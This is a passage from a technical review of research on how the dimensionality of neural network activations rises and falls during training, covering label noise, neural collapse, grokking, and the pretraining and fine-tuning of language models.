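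Larger activations are unlikely to explain the higher local dimension. In another comparison, Sun and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, one with nearly twice as many wrong labels as the other. At epoch 50, the network with more wrong labels had the higher local dimension in all 24 pairs, but the activations of these networks were smaller on average. The two sets of wrong labels also followed different rules, so the comparison isn't perfect.

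Sun and colleagues then compared correctly and incorrectly labelled training images within the same network. They linked all points within a certain distance of one another and gradually increased that distance, which made loops of linked points appear and later fill in. "Total persistence" adds up the range of distances over which each loop lasts. At epoch 10, the two groups did not differ detectably. By epoch 50, total persistence was 29% higher for the mislabelled images when the researchers had relabelled a quarter of the data, and 37% higher when they had relabelled half. Versions of the measure that ignore scale gave similar differences.

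At that point the network gave only 7–11% of the mislabelled images their assigned wrong labels, and still gave 71–79% their true ones. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2–3% of the images would receive their assigned label by chance, so memorisation had begun but was far from complete. The activations of mislabelled images apparently start to shift well before the network's answers change.

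Ordinary differences in the spread of the activations, rather than loops, may be enough to explain this shift. Sun and colleagues generated Gaussian clouds with the same class averages and covariances as the real activations. Once they subtracted the persistence of these clouds, they could no longer detect a difference between the two groups.

The pattern also varies between tasks. When half the labels were selected for random relabelling, persistence on CIFAR-10 test images started lower than in networks trained on correct labels and later became higher. The same architecture showed no such crossing on CIFAR-100. In a language model that sorts news articles by topic, label noise raised persistence from the first measurement onwards. The correlation between the participation ratio and persistence was 0.83 on CIFAR-10, close to zero on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and −0.32 on MNIST.

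## Can dimensionality fall after the training data are fitted?

A network's activations can keep changing long after it has fitted every training label. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, although a ResNet-18 with correct labels fitted its training images perfectly from about epoch 1,000. They compared each layer's activations at different epochs, using a similarity score that ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the deeper layers changed much more, and the final layer's activations near the end of training were unlike those at any earlier stage. The score doesn't measure whether dimensionality rose or fell. Studies that measured dimensionality directly often found that it fell, particularly in layers close to the output.

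### Classes that shrink to points

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied the last hidden layer of classifiers trained past zero training error. The activations for each class shrank towards the class average. The class averages moved until they were all equally far from the overall average and separated by equal angles. The output weights lined up with these averages, so the network came to assign each input to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse.

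With two classes, the class averages end up at opposite ends of a line. With three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. In general, C classes need C − 1 directions, because the deviations of their averages from the overall average sum to zero. The angle between any two deviations has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), so it is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

The covariance matrix of the activations splits into a part between classes and a part within them:

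$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W.$$

If $\Sigma_W$ vanishes, only the C − 1 equal variances of $\Sigma_B$ remain, so the dimensionality of a ten-class network approaches nine. Suppose a layer has 512 units, the class averages have a variance of 1 along each of nine directions, and activations within each class vary equally along all 512 directions.

| Within-class variance per direction | Total within-class variance ÷ total between-class variance | Participation ratio | Components for 99% of variance |
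| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 228 | 506 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 22 | 498 |
| 0.001 | 0.057 | 10 | 417 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0057 | 9.1 | 9 |

The participation ratio is already close to nine when the 99% rule still gives more than 400 dimensions, because hundreds of tiny variances can add up to more than 1% of the total. Saturation could therefore stay high through most of a collapse and then drop suddenly.

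Dimensionality can also rise towards nine. Suppose the averages of ten classes differ mainly in one direction, such as animals against vehicles, with a variance of 4 in that direction and 0.25 in each of the other eight. The participation ratio of the averages is then about 2, and it rises to 9 as the variances become equal. For a thousand-class ImageNet network, dimensionality would approach 999.

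The threshold count can rise even during a collapse, because it depends on the scale of the activations. If the within-class variance in the table falls from 0.01 to 0.001 of the between-class variance while all the activations grow elevenfold, the count at θ = 0.1 rises from 9 to 512, although the participation ratio falls from 22 to 10.

### What collapse requires

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and many learning rates. They used cross-entropy loss, balanced classes and weight decay, without data augmentation. They trained most networks for 350 epochs and the ImageNet networks for 300. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, they analysed the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

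They measured the shrinkage within classes by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, which Nguyen and colleagues later called dilation. It kept falling well after the training error had reached zero. But the pseudo-inverse $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is zero in every direction perpendicular to the class averages, so the measure leaves out variation there. It could approach zero while the activations still varied along the other 503 directions of the 512-unit layer, so it doesn't establish on its own that the whole cloud has only nine dimensions.

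Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used a measure without this gap. They divided the total variance within classes by the total variance between them, as in the table's second column. On training images, this ratio became very small in many of their networks. Although the networks had fitted every training label, the ratio did not always approach zero on CIFAR-10, SVHN or STL-10 (another ten-class photograph collection), so training activations often collapse, but not always.

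Weight decay should help the activations in each class collapse to their average. Suppose the output weights are fixed and the network can give each image any activations. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the activations, so the average loss at several points is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing each image's activations with its class average therefore can't raise the average loss, and it reduces the average squared size of the activations. A penalty on size, which weight decay imposes indirectly, favours this collapse. Without such a penalty, activations can vary in directions that don't affect the output without raising the loss.

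Several proofs of collapse use simplified models in which each activation can be set independently. A real network computes all its activations with shared weights, so it may be unable to merge a class completely. Weight decay may not be necessary, since Stephenson and colleagues saw each class's cloud of activations shrink in the late layers without it, even when the classes included mislabelled examples.

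### New images do not collapse

Papyan and colleagues argue that neural collapse brings better generalisation. Between the epoch when training error reached zero and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. Choosing learning rates by final test error favours runs that improved late, and scheduled cuts in the learning rate may have contributed to the gains. Collapse and good generalisation can therefore occur together, but the accuracy figures don't show that collapse causes the improvement.

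Hui and colleagues argue that collapse on training images and collapse on new images need separate claims. They define "strong" test collapse as every new image landing on the point for its correct class. This can't be a general property of training, because even a network trained on only ten images would have to produce activations that allow the best possible classification. "Weak" test collapse only requires each new image to land on one of the points, possibly a wrong one. This is possible in principle, but standard networks would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of exact points.

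When ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks were trained on five image collections for 80,000 steps, their test activations did not collapse in any setting. The number of dimensions can therefore approach C − 1 for training images while the activations for new images still spread out within their classes.

As Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test activations became tighter but the training activations became looser. The same happened with VGG-11 on images of clothing. They expect the difference in training collapse to disappear if training continued forever. When these runs stopped, however, the network with the most collapsed training activations was not the one that generalised best.

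Collapse can also discard information that would be useful for another task. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, then retrained it to recognise eight specific classes. More collapsed versions of the first network led to lower accuracy on the second task, and a dense network on MNIST gave a similar result. The more collapsed versions had also trained longer on the first task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training. If collapse were complete, so that a two-class network mapped every image to one of two points, and each point covered five of the ten original classes, no classifier using only those points could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten classes.

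### How noise can remove directions

Noise in training may also limit the size of the activations, as weight decay can. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a small batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. Recanatesi and colleagues argue that this noise compresses directions the task doesn't need.

They model it by adding independent random errors of variance σ² to the output weights $W_2$. For a hidden activation vector h, a correct output y and c outputs, the average squared error is then

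$$\Big\langle \lVert y-(W_2+\sigma\xi)h\rVert^2\Big\rangle = \lVert y-W_2h\rVert^2 + c\,\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Here ξ is a matrix of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Large activations amplify errors in the weights, so the noise has the same average effect as a penalty on the squared size of the activations.

The penalty acts unevenly. Suppose that the output weights multiply the activations along one direction by q. With the output weights fixed, the best activation along that direction is a fraction

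$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+c\sigma^2}$$

of what it would be without noise. If cσ² = 0.01, a direction with q = 1 keeps 99% of its size and one with q = 0.1 keeps half. A direction with q = 0 can't affect the output at all, so the penalty shrinks any activation along it to zero. In a linear hidden layer, only directions that the output weights use survive. A ReLU layer may need additional directions, because its activations can't be negative.

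The argument has two gaps when applied to late training. First, a network can also reduce the penalty by making all its activations smaller and its output weights larger, which removes no directions. Second, the noise in the model has constant strength, whereas real gradient noise depends on the remaining errors. With squared error, a perfectly fitted example has a gradient of zero, so the differences between batches disappear once the fit is perfect. Noise could therefore explain compression on the way to a perfect fit better than compression long afterwards.

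Recanatesi and colleagues tested the idea in a seven-layer dense network trained on clothing images. Adding noise to the weights during training made dimensionality drop more sharply from layer to layer. They report a similar effect from smaller batches but did not publish the measurements. Doubling the number of units in each layer of another network hardly changed its dimensionality, which is what we would expect if the task determines which directions survive.

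But training didn't reduce every measure of dimensionality. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate based on distances along the surface of the data rose in every layer measured, while the nearest-neighbour estimate fell in the final ones. The researchers suggest that the untrained network picks up local features and that training makes them affect the larger-scale arrangement of the activations. They compared networks only before and after training, so these results don't show when the compression happened.

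### A different kind of dimension

In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) tracked the "batch functional dimension" after the network had fitted the training data perfectly. This differs from the dimensionality of the activations. It is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Formally, it is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight and constant.

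Their smallest example has one hidden ReLU unit and three inputs, 0, 1 and 2:

$$f(x) = b\,\max(0,\,ax+c)+d.$$

If the unit is off for all three inputs, only d affects the outputs, so the functional dimension is 1. If it is on for all three, the outputs lie on a straight line whose slope and height can change, so the functional dimension is 2. If it is on for inputs 1 and 2 but off for 0, all three outputs can change independently, so the functional dimension is 3. The hidden activations span at most one dimension in every case, because there is only one unit.

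Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained a dense network with three hidden layers of 30 units on 6,000 MNIST images. The network had 25,720 weights and biases, and its functional dimension could be at most 25,630, since rescaling any of the 90 hidden units leaves the outputs unchanged. Training error reached zero at epoch 120, but they continued training to epoch 3,000. The functional dimension fell throughout on the training images and more gently on 20,000 test images. On random inputs it fell only from 25,630 to 24,769. Test error also kept falling slowly.

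Doubling the activations in a ReLU network can't cause this fall in functional dimension, which doesn't depend on how the network divides its scale between layers. The network's growing confidence might explain some of the fall. Its last step turns scores into probabilities, and as a probability approaches 1, its derivatives approach zero. Numerical rank calculations treat sufficiently small values as zero. A late fall in functional dimension means that fewer small weight changes affect the outputs, but the hidden activations could still be spreading out.

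### Grokking

In most classifiers, test accuracy changes little after the network has fitted the training data, so it is hard to tell whether compression matters. This is easier to test in grokking, where a network fits its training data, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. Researchers first described grokking in 2022 in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a maximum. In addition modulo 197, 155 + 88 gives 46. A network can fit the training examples either by learning the exact rule or by memorising them.

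In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 small transformers on modular division for 40,000 steps, varying the weight decay and the share of examples used for training. They estimated the dimension of the last layer's activations with TwoNN, which uses each point's two nearest neighbours. The estimate dropped suddenly when validation accuracy jumped. The lowest estimate averaged 8.53 in networks that grokked and 16.16 in those that didn't within the 40,000 steps. In some runs with little training data, the estimate rose briefly at the start of the jump before falling below its earlier level.

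*Less is More* reports a similar pattern on addition modulo 197. The experiment used two-layer transformers trained on between 10% and 50% of the possible sums, with five random starts for each share. The mean local dimension of the training activations rose at first. In runs that later generalised, it began to fall at about the time validation accuracy began to climb. In runs with only 10% or 15% of the sums, which didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, it stayed mostly flat after the rise. The local dimension therefore distinguished the runs that generalised from those that didn't, although training accuracy was almost perfect in all of them.

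Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) produced it on MNIST with dense networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers, each 400 units wide. They started with weights eight times the usual size, used weight decay and trained for 100,000 steps. Their "feature rank" counts the variances above a very small fraction of the largest one. In 12-layer networks with small training sets, the rank began to fall when test accuracy began to rise.

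With 7,000 training images, the 12-layer network's test accuracy improved in two surges. The rank fell from the start of training, rose during the first surge and fell again during the second. Since the rank rose while test accuracy was improving, an increase in dimensionality is not always a sign of overfitting.

The total size of the weights was much less informative. It declined smoothly and almost identically in networks with different amounts of training data, even though their feature ranks and test accuracies changed differently. Weight decay still affected whether grokking happened. With 2,000 training images, a weight decay of 0.005 gave no generalisation, 0.01 gave grokking and 0.05 gave two surges in test accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that falling rank corresponded with the start of generalisation across these settings. The unusually large starting weights may have exaggerated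 this correspondence, because they gave weight decay a lot of random structure to remove. Like other scale-free measures, feature rank can also fall simply because the largest variance grows.

### Does compression cause the improvement?

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tried to trigger grokking by compressing the activations directly. In unmodified dense networks learning modular addition, the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer had halved after 15,000–25,000 steps, but grokking took 250,000–500,000 steps. The timing of the collapse depends on how one defines collapse, since Kazanskii also describes the dimension as staying high for most of training and falling sharply near grokking.

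The intervention adds a penalty equal to the total variance outside the leading $d^*$ components:

$$L_{\text{dim}} = \sum_{j>d^*}\lambda_j.$$

Starting the penalty after 2,000 steps cut the average time to grokking from 362,000 steps to about 7,000. Targets of eight dimensions or fewer gave slower and less reliable grokking than targets between 16 and 64, and a very strong penalty could prevent grokking. Starting the penalty after only 500 or 1,000 steps worked less well than starting after 2,000, perhaps because the network had not yet formed useful features.

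The speed-up suggests that compression can help, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimensionality. Making all the activations smaller also reduces the penalty, so the faster grokking could come partly from a change in scale. The best average result came from the loosest target, 64 dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must become very low-dimensional to generalise.

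*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), by contrast, suggests that compression accompanies grokking rather than causing it. Its experiments limited the rank of a weight matrix throughout training. The control runs used a matrix written as a product of two others, without limiting its rank, because this factorisation can change training by itself. The results concern weights, however, and a penalty on activations could still help for other reasons.

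The order of events also depends on what one measures. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding weights, which turn each input number into a vector. In dense networks, this rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy jumped, and at the jump it was three to five times its final value. In a transformer, 87% of the compression had happened by the jump, but adding layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, reduced that share to 25%. Compression after the jump can't have caused it, and a single measurement at the jump would make the final solution look more complex than it is.

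### Regularisation and the limits of low dimensionality

Brown and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using different amounts of weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a layer during training. Stronger regularisation lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last layer on validation images. Within the usual range of settings, networks with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher validation accuracy, although all the networks had fitted their training data perfectly.

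In early layers the relationship was reversed, with validation accuracy higher when the intrinsic dimension after the first block was higher. The ratio between this early peak and the final value also predicted accuracy well. When Brown and colleagues regularised too strongly, the early dimension and validation accuracy both dropped rapidly, while the last-layer dimension continued to fall and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. A low dimension near the output is therefore useful only if earlier layers still extract enough varied features.

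Local dimension can nevertheless indicate when further training would improve a model. *Less is More* describes a language model trained to track what users want in a dialogue. Its validation loss reached a minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop. But mean local dimension was still falling, and the share of dialogue turns for which the model got the user's whole goal right was still rising. Both levelled off after roughly 25,000 batches.

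The paper's emotion-recognition experiment is less clear-cut. Local dimension fell, then rose as the model overfitted. During the rise, an average score that gives every emotion equal weight improved for about three epochs, while a score weighted towards common emotions declined from the end of the second epoch. So the rise in dimension accompanied better performance on rare emotions as well as worse performance on common ones.

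### When to expect a rise or a fall

Dimensionality is most likely to fall late in training near the output of a classifier trained on correct labels, with weight decay, for many epochs after a perfect fit. The fall is easiest to see when activations are measured on training images. A fall is also more likely on tasks with an exact rule, because the network can replace many memorised examples with a compact solution.

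A late rise in dimensionality is more likely when some labels are wrong, regularisation is weak, or the measured layer is wide and far from the output. Conv4 fits the last two conditions, as it has a wide convolutional output and no reported weight decay, but growth in scale could also explain its rising count.

Weight decay doesn't guarantee that dimensionality will fall. Janik and Witaszczyk trained ResNet-56 with weight decay, and its effective dimension still rose late in training. This result is compatible with neural collapse, which concerns one activation vector per training image. They measured test images, which don't collapse, and treated every position in an image as a separate point.

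Dimensionality may also rise in one layer of a network while it falls in another. In a preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a dense network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. The rising count in one layer of Conv4 therefore doesn't rule out a simultaneous fall closer to the output.

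## How does dimensionality change while a language model trains?

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it trains on hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens, and most of that text appears only about once. Conv4 saw the same photographs in every epoch, so it could keep lowering its training loss by learning the peculiarities of individual photographs. A language model gains little from learning the peculiarities of a page it will never see again. Its loss falls at about the same rate on text it has trained on and on new text, and pretraining usually has no stage in which one loss falls while the other rises.

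Language models overfit when their training text repeats. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers for a million steps on strings from an artificial language with 60 tokens in six categories. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode a string. The number is lower when the model gives the string a higher probability. A model that gives every token equal probability needs 35.4 bits, and one that has learned the grammar, but not which strings were in the training set, needs 20.9. At first, the number of bits fell towards 20.9 for both training and held-out strings. In the two larger models, it then dropped below 20.9 for training strings and rose above 20.9 for held-out strings. In the smallest model, both stayed close to 20.9. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the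 dimensionality of the activations.

In this artificial language, anything below 20.9 bits must be memorisation. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for English, so studies of pretraining often use "memorisation" more loosely to mean how closely a model's predictions follow the counts of short word sequences in its training text. Knowing that "States" often follows "United" is memorisation in this sense, but it also helps a model predict new text.

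### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through pretraining using checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save as it trains. The checkpoints came from two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The OLMo-2 models have 1 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, while the Pythia models range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, where they can depend on the whole text. From these activations they computed the effective rank and the exponent α, which is larger when the variances decay faster.

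The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction twice. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still warming up. An OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from step 1,000 produced repetitive text that ignored the context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold as the variance spread over more directions, a phase Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking". In the third phase, which they call "compression-seeking", the effective rank fell again because the leading directions accounted for a growing share of the variance.

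Larger activations can't explain these changes, since neither measure depends on overall scale. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and with other datasets, sample sizes and text lengths. There may be more than three phases, however, as OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in pretraining.

Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with simple counts to relate the phases to what the models were learning. For each token in the answer to a trivia question, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text, then counted which tokens followed it there. This run was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. They then computed the rank correlation between the answers' probabilities under these counts and under the model.

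The correlation rose during the expansion, peaked late in that phase, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself, rose suddenly at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of its improvement came during the compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short word patterns during the expansion and learn to use longer stretches of context during the compression. The researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational.

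The sudden rise on TriviaQA may come from steady improvement on single tokens, rather than from the model beginning to learn something different. If an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces the whole answer about 6% of the time. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, it produces the whole answer about 66% of the time. Multiple-choice questions don't require the model to get several tokens right in a row, and accuracy on SciQ, which is multiple-choice, rose more evenly.

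Effective rank also correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy across the checkpoints of each model, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 for the five larger Pythia models. But accuracy rises through most of pretraining, so almost any quantity that falls over the same period would correlate negatively with it.

### A toy model with the same phases

Li and colleagues also looked for the simplest system that would expand and then compress. In their toy model, each input is a vector, a linear layer turns it into d activations, and a second linear layer turns these into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Let the rows of H be the activations for the training inputs, and let W hold the output weights. Under gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss,

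$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\eta\,A\,W^{\top}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,H^{\top}A,$$

where η is the learning rate. Each entry of A is an error, the probability that the model gives to a token minus 1 if that token is correct and minus 0 if it isn't.

If the two layers start out balanced ($H^{\top}H = WW^{\top}$), they stay balanced and share the same singular values $\sigma_k$. These follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt} = \eta\,g_k\,\sigma_k, \qquad g_k = -u_k^{\top}A\,v_k,$$

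where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the patterns of inputs and output tokens that go with direction k, and $g_k$ measures how much of the remaining error has this pattern. A direction that is already strong therefore grows faster in absolute terms than a weak one with the same $g_k$. Frequent tokens contribute more errors to A at the start, so the model learns them first.

In simulations, the model first separates the activations for frequent tokens. These activations then expand as the model becomes more confident about those tokens, and the effective rank rises. Later, the activations for rare tokens begin to separate. The model has too few dimensions to give each rare token its own direction, so it reuses existing directions, particularly the strongest. From about step 200, the largest singular value grows faster than the second, and the effective rank falls.

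This compression need not remove anything, because the effective rank falls when one direction outgrows another, even if both are growing.

Li and colleagues then changed the toy model one condition at a time. When all tokens were equally frequent, the effective rank kept rising after the first phase. It also kept rising with four tokens and three dimensions, because four equally spaced classes need only three dimensions. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the effective rank rose and soon levelled off, and if the token frequencies were unequal, the model learned only the most frequent tokens. So compression in the toy model requires unequal token frequencies, fewer dimensions than the tokens need, and cross-entropy loss. Real language models meet all three conditions. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, for example, has 2,560 activations per layer and a vocabulary of about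 50,000 tokens.

The toy model is much simpler than a transformer. Its layers are linear, and its training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, so what it learns about one input barely carries over to the others. It also has no context and no new text to predict. Since its dimensionality still expands and then compresses, that pattern can arise without any change from memorising to generalising.

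Learning rare tokens might also explain why TriviaQA accuracy improves during the compression. In the toy model, compression begins when the model starts to learn rare tokens, and many trivia answers are rare names. If the same thing happens in language models, progress on rare tokens could both lower effective rank and improve trivia answers. Comparing accuracy on common and rare answers of the same length would be one way to test this.

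### Do other measures show the same rise and fall?

Two years earlier, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) had found in *The Shape of Learning* that intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined, while the model's performance kept improving. They used the same nearest-neighbour distance ratios as TwoNN, computed them on Wikipedia text and averaged the estimates over all layers. The pattern appeared in all six of their models: four sizes of Bloom (560 million to 7 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. TinyLlama had a higher dimension than the Bloom model of the same size, both at its peak and at the end of training, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine the level.

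They don't describe an initial collapse. Warm-up takes only about 1% of the training tokens for Pythia and 0.1% for Bloom, so the checkpoints may have missed a collapse during that time, or the nearest-neighbour estimate may not detect one. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no correlation between warm-up length and the later rise and decline, so the learning-rate schedule is an unlikely cause of those two phases.

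In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the share of variance held by the largest principal component also grew steadily during training before it levelled off. A dominant component lowers some measures of dimensionality far more than others. If one component in a layer of 2,560 units holds half the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other 2,559, the participation ratio is about 4 but the effective rank is about 101. Measuring the same checkpoints with the participation ratio could therefore miss much of the expansion.

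Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, repeated the effective-rank measurement in a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The effective rank again rose and then fell, at different times in different layers. They also compared a version pretrained from random weights with three that were first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data (formal logic, bracket-matching languages or simple algorithms such as sorting).

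The logic version had the lowest effective rank during the compression phase. It also did best on 17 simple language tasks, with a final accuracy of 87%, compared with 77% for the version with a random start. It reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens than the random-start version. This fits the idea that compression accompanies useful learning, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues trained each version only once for the full 100 billion tokens. They kept only tasks on which at least one of the versions with artificial data reached 80%, which would exclude any task on which only the random-start version did so. The logic version also predicted ordinary text no better than the bracket-matching version, despite its lower effective rank. Both had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.07, compared with 11.18 for the random-start version.

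"Compression" has a different meaning in *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026). Its measure is the mutual information between a layer's activations and the surrounding tokens. The researchers scale every activation vector to the same length, assign it in varying degrees to random reference points on a sphere, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. For activations Z and tokens X, the information is

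$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Z\mid X=x).$$

This is large when activations for the same token lie close together and activations for different tokens lie far apart. It doesn't count directions.

In OLMo-2 7B, the activations first gained information about the tokens that came next. At about the time the loss began to level off, they started to lose information about the current token while keeping information about the next one. The 32B model followed a similar course. The 1B model went through the first stage but not the second, and Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models have difficulty with this compression.

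Yet Li and colleagues also saw the three phases of effective rank in OLMo-2 1B, and Cheng and colleagues saw effective rank fall in a model a quarter of that size. So a model's variance can become concentrated in fewer directions without the loss of input information that Conklin and colleagues call compression. This also happens in the toy model, where effective rank falls even though no direction shrinks.

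At least the initial collapse isn't specific to language. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast numerical time series. When they started from random weights, the average effective rank across layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps, then rose somewhat. Random weights scatter the activations over many directions before the network has learned anything, so high dimensionality at that point is not a sign of rich features. When they started from the pretrained weights, the effective rank on the same data fell only from about 50 to 27. The pretrained version learned faster and made better forecasts, even though it used more directions.

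### What happens after pretraining?

Developers usually train a pretrained model further so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Li and colleagues measured the stages of this process in Tülu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model generates answers, and training reinforces the ones that pass the check.

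Effective rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during the third. Li and colleagues point out that the preference-tuning loss has the same form as one used in contrastive learning, where a network learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Contrastive learning also raises dimensionality in image networks.

They associate the rise during fine-tuning with a closer fit to the tuning data and worse results elsewhere. The evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which they fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, each on the same set of conversations. With later checkpoints, the loss on held-out conversations from that set kept improving, while the loss on a different set levelled off or got slightly worse. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank before fine-tuning, but they had also trained for longer, so this experiment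 can't separate the effects of dimensionality and more pretraining. It also doesn't test whether the directions added during fine-tuning do any harm.

Li and colleagues tested the model on mathematics competition problems before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. After 2,400 training steps, the model did better than before with 16 attempts but worse with 256. This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on some problems but stops it from trying unusual approaches on others. Suppose a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate rises from 11% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% with 256. The narrower range of answers is consistent with the lower effective rank, though the two could change together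 without one causing the other.

The training method doesn't always determine the direction of change. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. On school mathematics problems, the effective rank of these added weights fell under reinforcement learning at every learning rate tested. Under supervised fine-tuning, it rose at intermediate learning rates and fell at low and high ones. Activations may behave differently from weights, but these results are a reason not to assume that supervised fine-tuning always increases dimensionality.

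A fall in effective rank can accompany a loss of ability. When Roger and colleagues retrained all the weights of the pretrained Qwen model on numerical series, its effective rank on ordinary text dropped from about 165 to 25, and it became worse at predicting text. On the numerical series, effective rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

In other cases, the information survives. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, begin by arguing that we can't use effective rank to determine whether information was lost. If we multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix $G$, and the next layer multiplies them by $G^{-1}$, the network computes the same function. But the covariance of the activations changes from $C$ to $GCG^{\top}$, whose spectrum can be much more or much less concentrated. The layers in a real transformer restrict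 the choice of $G$, so the spectrum does reflect how the model learned, but it doesn't measure how much information the activations encode.

The experiments used artificial sequences with two hidden variables, only one of which affected the reward in post-training. The share of activation variance associated with the unrewarded variable fell by up to a factor of a thousand. In transformers trained without weight decay, a linear readout could still recover the information about that variable that mattered for next-token prediction more than 90% as well as before. After supervised fine-tuning, this information was almost fully recoverable, but the model's decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the unrewarded variable. When reinforcement learning included a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, the decisions still depended on that variable.

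Li, Zheng and colleagues had to apply strong weight decay for 50,000 steps to erase information, and even then the model lost only distinctions that neither the reward nor next-token prediction required. Tülu's effective rank may therefore have fallen because the model lost some information, stopped using it, or still used it but gave it less variance, and measuring the spectrum can't distinguish these cases.

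### Is the expansion noise?

The expansion in pretraining looks more like useful learning than like the late noise directions that Waleffe and Rekatsinas proposed for Conv4. It comes early, while the model is improving quickly on new text, whereas Conv4's count rose fastest after test accuracy had stopped improving. In Advani and Saxe's theory, overtraining requires repeated examples, and pretraining has few of them. The "memorisation" that peaks during the expansion consists largely of short patterns that recur in new text, so a direction that encodes them is a signal direction by this report's definition.

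Some of the new directions may still encode noise. A run of five tokens might occur only once in the training text, and what followed it could be due to chance. As in Conv4, timing also can't show which directions produced an improvement. Removing directions is a more direct test. When Li and colleagues kept only the strongest directions, SciQ accuracy fell sharply.

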